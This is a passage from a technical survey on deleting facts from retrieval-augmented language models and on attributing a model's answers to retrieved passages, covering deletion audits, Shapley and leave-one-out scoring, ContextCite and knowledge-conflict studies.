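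Zhao and colleagues ran this test on LMLM, the model that writes a query whenever it needs a specific fact. They deleted the ten authors' entries from its database without changing its weights, and LMLM passed the forgetting test with no loss of utility. They compared this with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains an ordinary model further to steer it away from the answers it should forget. NPO reduced the model's utility. Feldman and colleagues found the same pattern with Co-LMLM, the version that queries its store with a vector. In their test, NPO also worsened the model's answers about the authors it was supposed to remember.

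The advantage in utility is believable because deleting an entry doesn't change the weights. Its exact size is less certain. Zhao and colleagues caution that two of the three measures behind the utility score are not directly comparable between LMLM and ordinary models. A p-value above 0.05 also means only that the test did not detect a difference.

The more important limit is that the authors in TOFU are invented. For this test, Zhao and colleagues converted an existing model, Llama 3.2 1B, into an LMLM. Llama's original training data could not have included these authors, and the conversion left the stored values out of the training loss. But the original data certainly included Kampala, so deleting Uganda's capital from the database would probably not have stopped this model from producing it. TOFU therefore shows that deletion works for facts that a model can get only from its database.

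### An audit of single deletions

TOFU combines all the deleted facts into one p-value, which cannot show why any particular answer survived. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined deletions one fact at a time. They used the largest LMLM that Zhao's team had released, which has 382 million weights and learned from annotated text from the beginning. Without changing the model, they asked each question in three states:

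- FULL: the fact is in the database and the model can look it up.
- DEL-ON: the researchers have deleted the fact, but lookups still work.
- DEL-OFF: they have deleted the fact and switched lookups off.

A right answer in DEL-OFF must come from the weights (or a guess). Let $o$ be the right answer for fact $f$ and $Y(f, c)$ the model's answer in state $c$. Parametric leakage is

$$L(f)=\mathbb{I}\left[Y(f,\text{DEL-OFF})=o\right]$$

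where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Retrieval-mediated correctness covers the facts that the model gets right after deletion only when it can still look things up:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{I}\left[Y(f,\text{DEL-ON})=o \;\text{ and }\; Y(f,\text{DEL-OFF})\neq o\right]$$

To delete a fact, Raeesi and Roed used a list of alternative names to find and remove every triple that expressed it. If the list treats "USA" and "United States" as the same, deleting the triple that gives the capital of one also deletes the matching triple for the other. They then checked that no equivalent triple was left.

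The study used 100 facts from the database that comes with LMLM and built twelve small databases, four versions each for countries, politicians and sports. The Base version holds each fact once. Alias holds the facts only under alternative names. Noise adds entries that lead to the same answer by another route, and Collision adds similar entries that lead to a different answer.

The paper's example is the triple (United States, capital, Washington, D.C.). After it was deleted from the Noise database, another entry remained: (Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C.). Neither its subject nor its relation was on the list of equivalents. When the model looked up the capital, the system returned this entry as the closest match, and the model answered "Washington, D.C." as before. In the Collision database, the closest remaining entry was (United States, largest city,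 New York City), and the model incorrectly answered "New York City".

The full audit covered 2,038 pairs of a fact and a database. The researchers tested each pair with six phrasings, including a direct question, a sentence to complete and a question that followed worked examples, for a total of 12,228 deletions. In DEL-OFF, the model gave the deleted answer 14 times, a leakage rate of 0.11%. In DEL-ON, the rate of correct answers ranged from 0.7% on the released database to 13.6% on Noise. Raeesi and Roed conclude that whether such a model forgets depends mainly on how thoroughly the administrator cleans the database.

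Comparing the two deleted states supports them on the surviving answers. On Noise, 418 answers were right with lookups on and wrong with lookups off, and at most four answers changed in the other direction in any version of the database.

The paper also reports an "artifact rate", the share of right answers for which the system had retrieved no equivalent of the deleted triple. It matches $R(f)$ almost exactly, but this isn't independent evidence, because both measures count the right answers in DEL-ON if the weights do not leak a fact and no equivalent entry remains. Raeesi and Roed prove this, and take the match as a sign that their deletions were complete.

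### How much of the knowledge survived

A residual of 13.6% sounds modest, but the model was often wrong even before the deletions. On Noise it had given the exact answer only about 33% of the time. The last column of this table divides the score after deletion by the score before it:

| Database | Right before deletion (%) | Right after deletion, lookups on (%) | Share surviving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
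| Released with LMLM | about 46 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Base | about 33 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Alias | about 33 | 6.2 | 19 |
| Collision | about 46 | 7.2 | 16 |
| Noise | about 33 | 13.6 | 41 |

So on Noise, deletion left about two-fifths of the original score, but the share varied widely by subject. On the politicians version, the model scored almost zero with the database intact, so the deletions had almost nothing to remove. The countries version supplied 377 of the 418 surviving answers. The model's average F1 score on that version, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 0.58 before deletion to 0.36 after it, so about 62% of the score survived. On the sports version, only about 12% of the score survived.

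The model also scored 1% or less before any deletion on two other databases, the Base and Alias versions for sports. Together with the politicians version of Noise, they account for nearly a quarter of the 12,228 tests, and those tests are of very little use for measuring forgetting.

Raeesi and Roed conclude that the wording of the question has little independent effect on what survives deletion. This holds for the averages over all databases, where the residual was between 6.1% and 9.9%. But on the countries version of Noise, direct questions kept 74% of their F1 score after deletion, while prompts of the form "Tell me about X. X is famous for" kept 40%.

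Some answers may remain correct after deletion by coincidence. The audit's settings return the closest entry even when it falls below LMLM's usual similarity threshold. If someone deletes the entry for France's currency, the lookup might return Germany's, and the model would correctly answer "euro". That could explain part of the 3.7% on Base, which contains no deliberate duplicates. A system that rejected poor matches would avoid some of these answers.

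The figure for the released database is the most encouraging, but it is based on four right answers out of 600. They came from four different wordings, so a single fact could have produced all of them. Raeesi and Roed leave an audit of the full database to future work. The full database may be harder to clean than this sample suggests. According to Zhao and colleagues, it contains 8.5 million names for relations, about one for every six triples, so the same relation probably appears under many names. The custom databases hold between 100 and 240 facts each, too few to show what happens in a database that large.

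### Absent knowledge or a blocked habit

A leakage rate of 0.11% could mean that the model's weights do not hold the deleted facts, or only that the model never learned to answer without lookups, as may also be true of Co-LMLM.

There are signs that this happened in the audit. With lookups off, the model receives the word "unknown" where it expects a value, and Zhao and colleagues say they never trained it to continue from there. The audit's settings also make the model more likely to start a lookup, and so to receive "unknown". In the LMLM paper, the same model still scored 38.5% on T-REx with its database off. T-REx answers are easier to guess, and the right word counts anywhere in the first five, but the gap between 38.5% and 0.11% is hard to explain if the weights contain almost no facts.

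$L(f)$ also misses some knowledge because it counts only exact matches. On the countries version of Base, prompts that invited the model to continue a text produced no exact matches in DEL-OFF, but the outputs contained, on average, 18% of the words in the right answers, compared with 2.8% in DEL-ON. With lookups off, the model probably wrote longer passages, and some of them included the answer. The 18% is a reason to doubt that the true leakage rate is close to zero, but it doesn't measure that rate, because longer passages also contain more of the right words by chance.

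As a control, researchers could switch lookups off, put the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" in the prompt and ask for the capital. If the model still failed, its failures in DEL-OFF would be poor evidence about its weights. Researchers could also briefly train the model on unrelated facts to answer without lookups, then repeat the audit.

Until someone runs such controls, the audit supports only the claim that this model rarely states a deleted fact when the database returns nothing. That may be enough for an operator who only needs the deployed system to stop giving an answer, but not for someone who fears that an attacker will retrain the model or question it in unusual ways. The result also comes from a single small model, which was tested only on simple facts in English and always generated the most probable next token.

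### Copies, summaries and caches

Raeesi and Roed suggest two ways to deal with near-duplicates. The first is to delete every triple whose vector is close to that of the deleted triple. This would remove the entry about the seat of government, but it might also remove true and harmless entries, such as the one about New York City. The second is to keep one master record for each fact and store alternative wordings as pointers to it. This makes deletion cleaner but requires a person or program to recognise duplicates when they enter the store. Passages of ordinary text would be harder to organise this way, because one passage about Uganda may state twenty facts.

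An AI agent with long-term memory may create further copies of information by summarising a conversation, and the summary remains when the user deletes the conversation. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that records which items derive from which memories. When someone deletes a memory, the system immediately blocks it from retrieval and then removes the items derived from it. Because a summary may draw on several memories, deleting it could also destroy information the user wanted to keep.

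The database software seems to be the smallest problem. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, deleted records from five vector databases in 270 trials. None of the databases returned a deleted record among its top 40 results.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues nevertheless argue that a deleted record leaves a trace, because the remaining search results shift. In 53 of 54 comparisons, deleting the top-ranked record changed the average vector of the top five results more than deleting a similar record from outside the top five. But the shift would occur even if the deletion were perfect, because removing one of the top five always brings in a replacement, and removing a lower-ranked record normally does not. The paper reports that rebuilding the whole index failed to remove the shift. An index rebuilt without the record should have no trace of it, so this result also suggests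 that the shift doesn't come from leftover data. Someone who compares the results before and after the deletion may still be able to infer that a record has disappeared.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "split forgetting" for a deletion that succeeds in one place while another path still exposes the information. For example, an operator may delete a record containing an address while a cache still holds that address. The survey recommends testing the whole system after a deletion, with and without retrieval, and checking caches, backup copies and rebuilt indexes.

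### When the generator already knows the fact

In ordinary RAG, old information can still appear in the output after every copy in the store has been corrected or deleted, because the generator is usually a general-purpose model that learned millions of facts in training. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, explains that operators can use the store to make such a system appear to forget, even without access to the model's weights. This controls what the system outputs but leaves the knowledge in the model.

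Feldman and colleagues tested SmolLM2, an ordinary model with 360 million weights, with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. On TriviaQA, it scored 52.2% with the passages and 25.4% without them. Removing every passage, a far more drastic step than deleting one entry, left about half of the score. On SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are much more obscure, the score fell from 17.9% to 1.4%. Larger models hold more facts in their weights, so deleting a well-known fact from their retrieval stores should have even less effect.

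Deletion works better for private records. Mukkuzhi and colleagues describe a patient, Alice, who asks a healthcare provider to erase the record of her insulin prescription. If the generator never saw the record in training, deleting it from the store, along with any summaries and cached copies, removes it from the system. Deleting the entry for Kampala doesn't have this effect, because the generator can still supply the answer from its weights. An instruction to answer only from the documents may not prevent this. The generator that named William Blake did so just after generating a statement that the documents did not contain the answer.

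When a fact is also in the generator's weights, deletion is a weak test of where an answer came from. In the audit's terms, $L(f)$ is 1, so $R(f)$ is zero by definition, even if a forgotten duplicate in the store prompted the answer. The model outputs "Kampala" before and after the deletion, and nobody can tell which source produced either answer.

Replacing the fact is more informative, because the store and the weights then contain different answers. If an operator changes "Kampala" to "Jinja" and the model outputs "Jinja", the entry must have influenced it. KARLA almost always passed this test, but its developers had trained it to query its database. A general-purpose generator may keep outputting "Kampala" despite the correction.

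## Tracing an answer by changing the retrieved text

If we edit the store and ask the question again, we learn only whether the answer changed. We learn more by measuring how much the answer's probability changes. Suppose a RAG system retrieves ten passages and its generator answers "Kampala" with a probability of 0.9. We can delete one passage from the prompt, run the generator again and measure the new probability of "Kampala". If it has fallen to 0.4, the passage mattered, even if "Kampala" is still the most likely answer.

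Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this task context attribution in *ContextCite*. It measures how much each part of the model's input changed the answer, so it can catch mistakes that a search for supporting text would miss. If the generator misreads a passage and answers "Entebbe", nothing in the prompt supports the answer, but removing the misread passage should make that answer less likely.

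### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest score is leave-one-out, the drop in the answer's log-probability when one passage is missing:

$$\text{LOO}_i=\log p(y\mid x,C)-\log p(y\mid x,C\setminus\{z_i\})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the generator's original answer, $C$ the retrieved text and $z_i$ the missing passage. In each run, the software feeds the original answer back to the generator and records the probability of each token, without generating new text. This takes one run with the full text and one more for each passage, so ten passages need 11 runs (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*). Scoring single sentences is more precise but needs many more runs. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that measures how far the generator's output probabilities shift as a whole, using a standard distance between distributions.

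Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence changes the meaning of "He" from Charlie to John. The score can also miss a source when one part of an answer follows from another. If the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the software keeps the first sentence in place while it scores the second, so the age stays likely even without the passage that gives the birth year.

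### Two passages with the same answer

A more serious problem arises when the retriever returns the same fact twice, as it often does. Suppose passages A and B both state that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. These are invented probabilities for "Kampala":

| Passages in the prompt | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Only A | 0.9 |
| Only B | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other passage is still there. In plain probabilities, leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, even though the two together raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined because it has two causes, either of which would have been enough.

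Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this case better. Imagine adding the passages to the prompt one at a time, in a random order, and crediting each with the increase it causes. If A comes first, it raises the probability by 0.7. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its average is 0.35, and so is B's. For $m$ passages,

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\left[U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-U(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

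where the sum covers every possible order $\pi$, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of passages that come before passage $i$ in that order, and $U$ is the value of a set of passages, here the probability of the answer. The credits always add up to the total effect, in this case 0.7. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list this among four properties that only Shapley values have together. Two others are that interchangeable passages get equal credit and that a passage that never makes a difference gets none.

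The main drawback is the amount of computation, since an exact calculation needs the value of every possible set of passages. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets and 20 have over a million. Sampling some of the orders takes less computation, but Randl and colleagues found that approximations become much less accurate with few samples. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses such scores to shorten prompts, concludes that leave-one-out is reasonable when computation is limited and that Shapley values are more accurate.

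Patel and colleagues avoid the repeated runs altogether. They want search engines to pay publishers in proportion to what each source contributes. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set $S$ of sources is then

$$U(S)=\sum_j w_j\max_{i\in S}v_{ij}$$

where $w_j$ is the importance of point $j$ and $v_{ij}$ is source $i$'s support for it. Only the best source for each point counts, which makes the Shapley values easy to calculate exactly. If two sources support a point with scores of 1 and 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the better one keeps the remaining 0.4, so they get 0.7 and 0.3.

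On a set of questions that require combining several documents, MaxShapley's choice of relevant sources overlapped with human annotations at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. It used 5.4% of the tokens that the exact calculation needed. But MaxShapley never reruns the generator with a source removed, so it measures how well each source supports the answer and cannot show whether the source influenced it. Crediting sources this way may be fair to publishers, but it doesn't explain why the system gave a particular answer.

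### Random removals and a linear fit

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, does rerun the generator, but it removes about half of the text at a time. It has three steps:

1. Make a number of random versions of the prompt, keeping or dropping each sentence with equal chance, and record the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer. The list $v$ has a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one dropped.
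2. Convert each probability to its logit, $g(v)=\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but logits can take any value, which suits a linear formula.
3. Find the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ that best predict the logits from the sentences kept.

The third step uses LASSO, a form of linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. With $K$ random versions, it minimises

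$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(g(v_k)-b-\sum_i w_i v_{k,i}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The penalty sets the weights of most unimportant sentences to exactly zero, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores. This works with few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed in theory grows only with $k\log d$. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 99.

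Those 32 runs take roughly 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, according to the paper, but they can run in parallel, and the same runs work for every statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the answer's log-probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity for both models they tried. The researchers also planted malicious instructions in the text, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

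An unpenalised linear fit to all four cases gives passages A and B a weight of 1.79 each, so it credits both, as Shapley values do. But in a linear formula, each passage adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. Its predictions for "Kampala" are therefore 0.38 with neither passage, 0.79 with one and 0.96 with both, when the true values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to be less reliable when many sources repeat a fact, and suggest testing the fit on a few random versions that it was not trained on.

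### Making leave-one-out cheaper

AttriBoT keeps leave-one-out as its target and looks for ways to calculate it faster. It combines several shortcuts:

- Caching: two prompts that differ only from the fifth passage onward share all the calculations for the first four. Reusing these halves the work in theory and made the runs about 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- Hierarchy: the software removes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few that matter most, and scores single sentences only within those. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
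- Proxy models: a small model from the same family scores the large model's answer. The scores from an 8-billion-weight Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-weight one, and even a model with 1 billion weights reached 0.88.

Together these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast, so that attributing an answer takes less time than generating it. The proxy model is the riskiest shortcut for well-known facts. A small model that never learned Uganda's capital would depend on the passage, so its score would overstate the passage's importance to a large model that could have answered without it.

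The method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) uses a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the text. It gives each piece of text a weight. A weight of 0 leaves the piece in place, a weight of 1 hides it from the model's attention components, and values in between weaken it. The answer's log-probability is a smooth function of these weights. One pass of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, shows how slightly weakening each piece would change the log-probability. But removing a piece completely can have a different effect, which depends on the function's higher-order terms. Liaw and colleagues estimate these terms from derivatives in random directions.

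They prove that all the leave-one-out values can be estimated to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ with a number of calls of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

and that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of calls, but a text ten times as long needs no more of them. The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, and each call costs more than an ordinary run. It also requires access to the model's weights.

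The experiment gave Llama 3.2 1B only twelve short texts, one of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues scored that text by removing it directly and used their estimates only for the eleven irrelevant ones. They describe the test as a proof of concept and say that running all twelve removals might have been faster. Reducing the computation that leave-one-out requires also would not change the score of zero it gives passages A and B.

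### How the methods compare

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and *TokenShapley* (2025) on newer models. TracLLM combines leave-one-out scores with a search through long texts, and TokenShapley calculates Shapley-style values for single tokens. The table shows how well each method's scores predicted the effect of random removals on Qwen 3 32B, measured by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect.

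| Method | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| TracLLM | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The test favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to random removals, so it is impressive that AttriBoT comes so close without using them. When Trinh and colleagues removed only the highest-ranked piece of text, the better method depended on the model. On HotpotQA with Qwen 3 8B, the answer's log-probability fell by 92 when they removed AttriBoT's choice and by 45 when they removed ContextCite's. With Llama 3 8B, it fell by 23 and 42 respectively. Exact leave-one-out ranks the pieces by this drop, so no method could beat it here. AttriBoT's approximations probably explain why it did worse than ContextCite on Llama.

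Scores based on the model's attention weights need only one run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that these scores came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces text through long conversations, found attention-based scores more accurate than ContextCite at locating the relevant text within a turn for all four of its models, even though ContextCite needed 64 runs per call.

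### Needed and used

Suppose the generator learned Uganda's capital in training and gives "Kampala" a probability of 0.9 with no passages. All four rows of the earlier table then become 0.9, so leave-one-out, Shapley values and a linear fit all give each passage a score of 0. These scores are correct in the sense that the generator didn't need either passage. But it may still have used them, for example by copying the name from passage A, even though it would have recalled the name without A.

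So a removal test can show whether the answer would have been as likely without a passage, but not what the generator drew on when it wrote the answer. In the 2020 RAG system, for example, a passage seemed to prompt the title *The Sun Also Rises*, which the weights could then complete. Removing such a passage could make the title less likely, even if most of its words came from the weights.

To control what the models knew, Trinh and colleagues trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared the attribution scores before and after. Each of the 1,987 test questions came with six passages, three from that collection and three from texts left out of the training. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the answer's log-probability, shifted downward after the training. Their rankings of the passages also changed, with agreement before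 and after between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical and two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3. TokenShapley's scores, which use the model's internal vectors, hardly shifted, but they had also been the worst at predicting the effect of removals.

The researchers then adapted each method to label passages as either new to the model or already covered by its training. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that a low score is ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or the model's training may already have covered its content. The result is weaker evidence about whether the methods can detect use, because the correct labels recorded which collection a passage came from, and a model may well use a passage that repeats something from its training. Even a perfect measure of use could therefore do badly on this test. *Cited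 but Unused* (2026) also found that removing whole passages is a weak way to detect answers from memory.

Changing "Kampala" to "Jinja" in both passages is a more informative test than removal, but it doesn't show where "Kampala" came from in the original run, because an unexpected name may influence the generator more than one that agrees with its weights.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating evidence

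Methods that need the probability of a fixed answer are hard to use on commercial models that don't reveal it. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, instead let the model write a new answer after each change. The retriever, BM25, supplied five passages for each question. The researchers picked one passage to change, preferably one that the model said it had used and that annotators had marked as relevant. They removed it, replaced it with a passage that did not support the answer, or added a second copy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

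| Change to the passage | Qwen 3 8B, HotpotQA | Qwen 3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| Removed | 28.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| Replaced | 27.0 | 37.0 | 49.0 |
| Duplicated | 58.5 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

Qwen scored 58% on HotpotQA with all five passages and 22% in a separate run without any. Removing one important passage therefore caused most of the drop seen when all five were removed. These questions need facts from two articles, so one missing passage often makes them impossible to answer. Removing a passage at random would probably lower the score less.

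Jain and Vedam also measured changes in the model's behaviour, combining the passages it listed as used, its answer and its stated confidence into one "trace divergence" score. On HotpotQA, Qwen's score was 0.63 after a passage was removed and 0.07 after one was duplicated. Part of the gap is automatic, because a model can't list a passage that is no longer in the prompt. Duplication still produced some divergence, although the share of correct answers stayed the same. In one case, the model gave the same correct answer with a second copy of a passage in the prompt, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5.

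Another test measured how often overdetermination occurs. For 51 questions, the retriever had found at least two of the passages annotators had marked as relevant. Removing one of the two lowered the average answer F1 score by 0.21 or 0.19, depending on which was removed, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. In seven cases, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the model fail. One of these questions asked for a series of books, and either the article on *Animorphs* or the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* was enough to identify it. Leave-one-out would have given neither article any credit. Seven of 51 is a sizeable share for a dataset whose questions are meant to need two different articles, and ordinary searches may return many more duplicates.

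### Scores as a training signal

Removal tests can also train models to cite better. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, started from a model that writes the numbers of the supporting sentences after each statement. For a statement $r$ with cited sentences $E$, they add up two quantities. One is the drop in log-probability when the cited sentences are missing, and the other is the change when only those sentences remain. The terms for the full text cancel, which leaves

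$$\text{reward}(E)=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

The model generates ten candidate citations for each statement, and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model, without human labels, to prefer these citations to its original ones, so that it no longer needed to generate the extra candidates.

They tested the citations on LongBench-Cite, where GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement. The average F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of the citations, rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with the best of ten proposals, to 77.9 with training and to 79.1 with both. ContextCite, applied to the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. The comparison isn't quite fair to ContextCite because it is meant to find the sentences that influenced the model, and GPT-4o judged only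 support.

The reward fails in the same cases as other removal tests. In the example with passages A and B, citing only A scores log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0, because B keeps the answer likely. Citing both scores log 0.9 − log 0.2, or about 1.5, so the reward is higher for listing every duplicate. If the model can already name the capital without the passages, every citation scores 0, even one to an irrelevant sentence, so the reward can't train the model to cite the right sentence. Trinh and colleagues raise a similar concern about SelfCite. SelfCite's gains on LongBench-Cite suggest that these cases are not common enough to spoil the training, but they are weak evidence about well-known facts in particular.

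### When the generator reads a summary

All of these tests assume that the generator reads the retrieved passages themselves. To save money, many systems compress the passages first. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how this affects citations, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the generator. Another model judged whether the cited text supports each statement. Mody scored the citations against the text that the generator had read and against the original sentences. These are the results for 944 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions:

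| Compression | Share of text kept | Citation precision, text as read | Citation precision, original sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Keep the top-ranked passages | 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Keep selected sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Drop single tokens (LLMLingua-2) | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Write a summary (RECOMP) | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The summaries look best when we check the citations only against them. In one case the system correctly reported its source's statement that Virginia has 34 state parks, but the "Document 1" it cited was a summary with no link to any retrieved passage. Mody uses the term "attribution laundering" for counting agreement with such a text as support from the original sources.

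RECOMP keeps no record of which sentences a summary came from, so Mody's software had to find them afterwards. It took the ten sentences with the most similar wording and accepted only those that implied the summary text on their own. An accurate summary that combined two sentences could fail this test, so the score of 0.12 doesn't mean that 88% of the citations were wrong. The gap was about as large when a different model judged the support for 100 of the questions, but no human checked the judgments. LLMLingua-2 only deletes tokens, and its score was low partly because Mody's software did not record where the remaining ones came from.

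Mody measured support and did not test whether the cited text influenced the answer, but summaries complicate removal tests too. Removing a summary sentence shows whether that sentence mattered, but not which retrieved passages did. Testing a passage would require removing it, running the summariser again and scoring the answer with the new summary, whose other sentences might also have changed. Selecting whole sentences from the passages avoids this problem because each one keeps its link to the source, but useful sentences get lost. As the share of text kept fell from 100% to 26% and then 6%, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the system's responses fell from 34% to 26% and then 15%.

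## Tracing an answer inside the network

Changing "Kampala" to "Jinja" in a retrieved passage creates a knowledge conflict, where the passage and the model's parametric memory give different answers. The model's answer then shows which one it followed. To learn how information from the passage reaches the answer, researchers have to examine the generator's layers.

### Text against memory

Models don't consistently prefer either source. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked eight models factual questions without any documents and had each one write out its answer with some background. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage in favour of a different answer. Against the answer that Paris was the capital of the Kingdom of France, for example, it described a royal palace in Néma. The researchers counted how often each model gave its remembered answer ($f_m$)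 and how often the opposing one ($f_c$), and calculated a memorization ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{f_m}{f_m+f_c}$$

These are the ratios on PopQA, in percent:

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against memory | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| One for, two against | 30.0 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
| One for, one against | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| Two for, two against | 63.3 | 75.4 | 65.1 |

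The models nearly always dropped a remembered answer when nothing in the prompt supported it. Earlier experiments had found that models kept their remembered answers more often, but those experiments only swapped one name for another in an existing text. When Xie and colleagues did the same, replacing Washington, D.C. with London in a sentence about the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which the rest of the sentence fitted. A test that changes "Kampala" to "Jinja" in a passage full of other facts about Kampala may therefore understate how much the passage influences the model.

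The paper attributes the higher ratios on mixed evidence to confirmation bias. A model with no preference would score 50% on balanced evidence, so GPT-4's scores fit this explanation, but ChatGPT's 43.0% with one passage on each side does not. Passage order also mattered, as Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage came first.

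More recent models also tend to follow a single source. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed five of them one sentence with a wrong answer, such as a false director for a film. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted that answer:

| Model | Sentence and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
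|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

Without the sentence, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to override. But even for the best-known third of subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer in 98.7% of cases. The instruction made the largest difference. When instructed to use only the document, all five models did so every time.

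Retrieved text overrides a model's stored knowledge more easily for some facts than others, though researchers disagree about which. Jeripity Venkata found that once a model had given its own answer, that answer was harder to override for popular subjects, and that the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry made no difference. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that answers were hardest to override for facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about stable facts, which may explain the difference. If the second result holds more widely, RAG is least effective at correcting models on changing facts, for which engineers most need an up-to-date store.

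Whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory can depend as much on the prompt's wording as on the fact in question. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements about capitals, followed by a question. Larger models relied more on memory, but changing only the form of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same kind of paragraph lowered that share in some other models. A model's general tendencies are therefore weak evidence of where a particular answer came from.

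### Blocking the path from the passage

Two studies from 2024 looked for the source of an answer inside the network with causal tracing, the form of activation patching that adds noise to a run and then restores clean values. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 with short texts, written by GPT-4, that each stated the answer once. They restored the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the question's subject, where Meng and colleagues had found factual recall. In Llama 2, this raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.2 without such a text in the prompt, but by only 0.0375 with one.

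The comparison covered only 50 questions, and the two conditions were not quite equal. When there was a text, the researchers added noise to all of it as well as to the subject, and the noisy text may have interfered with recall.

Wadhwa and colleagues also blocked the final token's attention to specific earlier tokens. If blocking a connection makes the answer less likely, the model was using that connection. Blocking attention to the question's subject lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%, while blocking attention to the answer word in the text lowered it by 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2. They call this a "shortcut", meaning that the model takes the answer from the text instead of recalling it.

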